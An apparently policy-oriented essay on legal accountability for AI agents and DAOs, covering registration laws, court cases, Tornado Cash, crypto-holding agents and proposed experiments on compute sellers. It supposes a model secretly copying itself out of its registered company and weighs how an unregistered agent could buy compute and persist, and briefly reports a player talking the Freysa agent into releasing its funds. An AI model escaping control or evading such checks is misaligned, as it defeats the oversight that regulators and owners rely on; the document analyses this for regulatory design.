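Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 began letting a DAO register as a type of limited liability company. Registration protects members from liability for the DAO's debts, but the DAO must keep a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. Wyoming's original law also required a DAO run by algorithm to use smart contracts that people could change, and it dissolved any DAO that did nothing for a year. Arbel and colleagues consider the A-corp only a modest step beyond these statutes, because both let secure software replace human managers.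 But DAOs usually hide their members, whereas the A-corp is meant to reveal its owners.

Courts have found people to hold responsible even when a DAO never registered. The founders of bZeroX, a platform for trading with borrowed money, transferred control of it to a DAO in 2021 and told users that this would help protect the platform from regulators. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO, by then called Ooki DAO, and delivered the papers through a help chat on its website and a post in its forum. The DAO never appeared in court. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that it was a "person" under commodities law, fined it about $644,000 and ordered its website to close.

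*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned the liability of a DAO's members. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn interest-like rewards, and a man who lost money on its tokens sued. Lido's defenders argued that it was only software, but in November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that, on the facts alleged, it could be a general partnership under California law, which would make each partner liable for its debts. He let the claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run it and dismissed the claims against a fourth. The ruling came early in the case, so the plaintiff still had to prove his allegations.

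The two cases give large token holders a reason to register a DAO, because partners in an unregistered one may have to pay its debts themselves. But that reason applies only to people with assets to lose. If an AI agent held all the tokens, a court could declare the DAO a partnership with a single partner and still have no person to collect the debts from.

### Programs that nobody can change

Tornado Cash shows a limit of existing law. It is a set of smart contracts that pools many users' cryptocurrency, making payments hard to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Some of its contracts are immutable, so nobody, including the people who wrote them, can alter or remove them.

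Six users challenged the sanctions. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the immutable contracts were not property. The sanctions statute lets officials block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court reasoned that nobody can own something that nobody can control or keep others from using. The court left any change in the statute to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

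A Dutch court sentenced one of the programmers to more than five years in prison in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, though it could not agree on the more serious charges.

An AI agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash runs on smart contracts, whose small calculations are each repeated by thousands of computers around the world, and users pay those computers a fee. A large language model needs vastly more calculation for every answer, so in practice it runs on particular chips that somebody owns and powers, and a court can order that owner to switch them off. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download, but each copy still needs a computer to run.

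Courts can also act against property without finding its owner. Maritime courts have long arrested ships over unpaid debts, and in October 2025 American prosecutors filed a claim against 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, which they linked to fraud run from Cambodia. A legislature could allow such a case against an agent's assets. It would succeed only if officials could obtain the secret keys that control the money, and in the bitcoin case the government already had them.

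### Agents that hold their own money

Several AI agents have had cryptocurrency of their own since 2024. The sums are small, except where people traded tokens linked to an agent.

| Agent | Money involved | People behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal (2024) | A $50,000 gift from the investor Marc Andreessen; holdings later above $1 million | Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, who approved its posts |
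| Freysa (2024) | A prize fund of about $47,000 | A team that withheld its names at first |
| ai16z, an AI-themed investment fund (2024–25) | Tokens briefly valued at over $2 billion; the fund itself held far less | Shaw Walters, a programmer |
| AIXBT (2025) | About $106,000 lost to an intruder | An operator whose control panel the intruder entered |
| Lobstar Wilde (2026) | Tokens nominally worth about $250,000, sent to a stranger by mistake | A developer at OpenAI |

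Neither Truth Terminal nor Freysa became rich by running a business. Truth Terminal got most of its money from strangers who gave it tokens in the hope that its posts would promote the tokens. Freysa was a game in which players paid to send messages to an agent instructed not to release its funds, and after a few hundred attempts one player talked it into paying out.

Each agent in the table had at least one person who could change its instructions or take over its accounts, so "autonomous" was more a marketing term than an accurate description of who controlled it. But the makers of these agents sought attention. An agent with no human behind it, or with one who wanted to hide, would be less likely to appear in such a table.

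### Is an unregistered agent unbanked?

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent outside their registry could not do much harm, because it would struggle to get the computing power it needs to run. They imagine a model that secretly copies itself out of its A-corp. The copy has no money or legal standing, so it is "effectively unbanked". A seller of computing power would rather deal with an A-corp, which it could sue over an unpaid bill.

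The claim about money is already doubtful. In decentralised finance, where smart contracts replace banks, an address controlled by software can trade and lend without an account in a person's name. Gong describes x402, a payment method from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay for online services in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. In regulated finance, Gong explains, a software agent still cannot simply become a customer, because it has to pass identity checks and someone has to accept liability for it.

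Governments keep some control over stablecoins because issuers can freeze them, which no company can do with bitcoin. An American law of July 2025 requires issuers to have this ability, and Tether, the largest issuer, says it has frozen billions of dollars' worth of its coins.

Being unable to sue an AI agent may not stop a data centre from selling to it, because the data centre can demand payment in advance. The right to sue matters most to sellers that deliver before they are paid. Some hosting companies and marketplaces for spare chips accept cryptocurrency and ask for little identification, and others knowingly serve criminals. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company that they accused of renting servers to a ransomware gang.

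Arbel and colleagues' argument here depends on sellers having a legal duty to check credentials, which few governments have created. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but two years later it had not adopted the rule. Arbel and colleagues' own reasons for requiring the checks by law therefore count against their argument.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, doubt that a central registry can keep up, since people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that share no registrar. They propose that agents carry credentials cryptographically tied to a model, its behaviour and a responsible human. This would let sellers in any country check a buyer without a treaty, but it would not affect sellers who don't want to check.

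An agent would not need much money to keep running. If eight advanced chips together rent for $20 an hour, they cost about $175,000 a year, so an agent with $1 million could run on them for more than five years without earning anything.

An unregistered agent would find it much harder to grow, because sellers who don't check registration can charge more. Suppose an agent earns $120 a month and spends $100, including $40 on computing. If unregistered buyers pay 50% extra for computing, its costs rise to $120 and its profit disappears. If only $10 of its spending is on computing, the same surcharge leaves it a profit of $15. The agent would also have to trust the seller, who could copy its data, take its money or switch it off, and it could not go to court.

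An agent that relies on illicit trade is also limited by the size of that market. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, much of it linked to parties under sanctions. A firm that produced 1% of world output would need a value added of about $1.2 trillion a year. Even if a single agent had received all the illicit payments, they would have amounted to about an eighth of that. An agent that dealt only with sellers and customers who don't check its identity could last for years and do serious damage, but it could not plausibly outgrow the economy. To do that, it would have to deal with ordinary businesses through companies with human names on their paperwork, and officials would again have to check whether those names are real.

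### How to test both claims

If Argentina's Congress passes the bill, or if a large economy adopts a size limit or compulsory registration, researchers could use the change as a natural experiment on regulatory arbitrage, recording separately where AI-run firms register, buy computing power and sell. If only the registrations move, rules that apply to whoever sells in a market would still work. If firms also stop selling in the strict countries and grow faster elsewhere, only an agreement among the largest economies would limit their share of the world economy.

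For agents without owners, regulators could commission a version of the shell-company experiment. Buyers working for the regulator would ask a large sample of computing suppliers for service without proving who they were, and record how many agreed, how much they offered to sell and at what price. If refusals were common, or the surcharge exceeded the profit agents earn on their computing, Arbel and colleagues would be broadly right even before any law took effect. If most suppliers sold large amounts at the normal price, the registry would need duties on sellers from the start, in most of the countries with specialised data centres.
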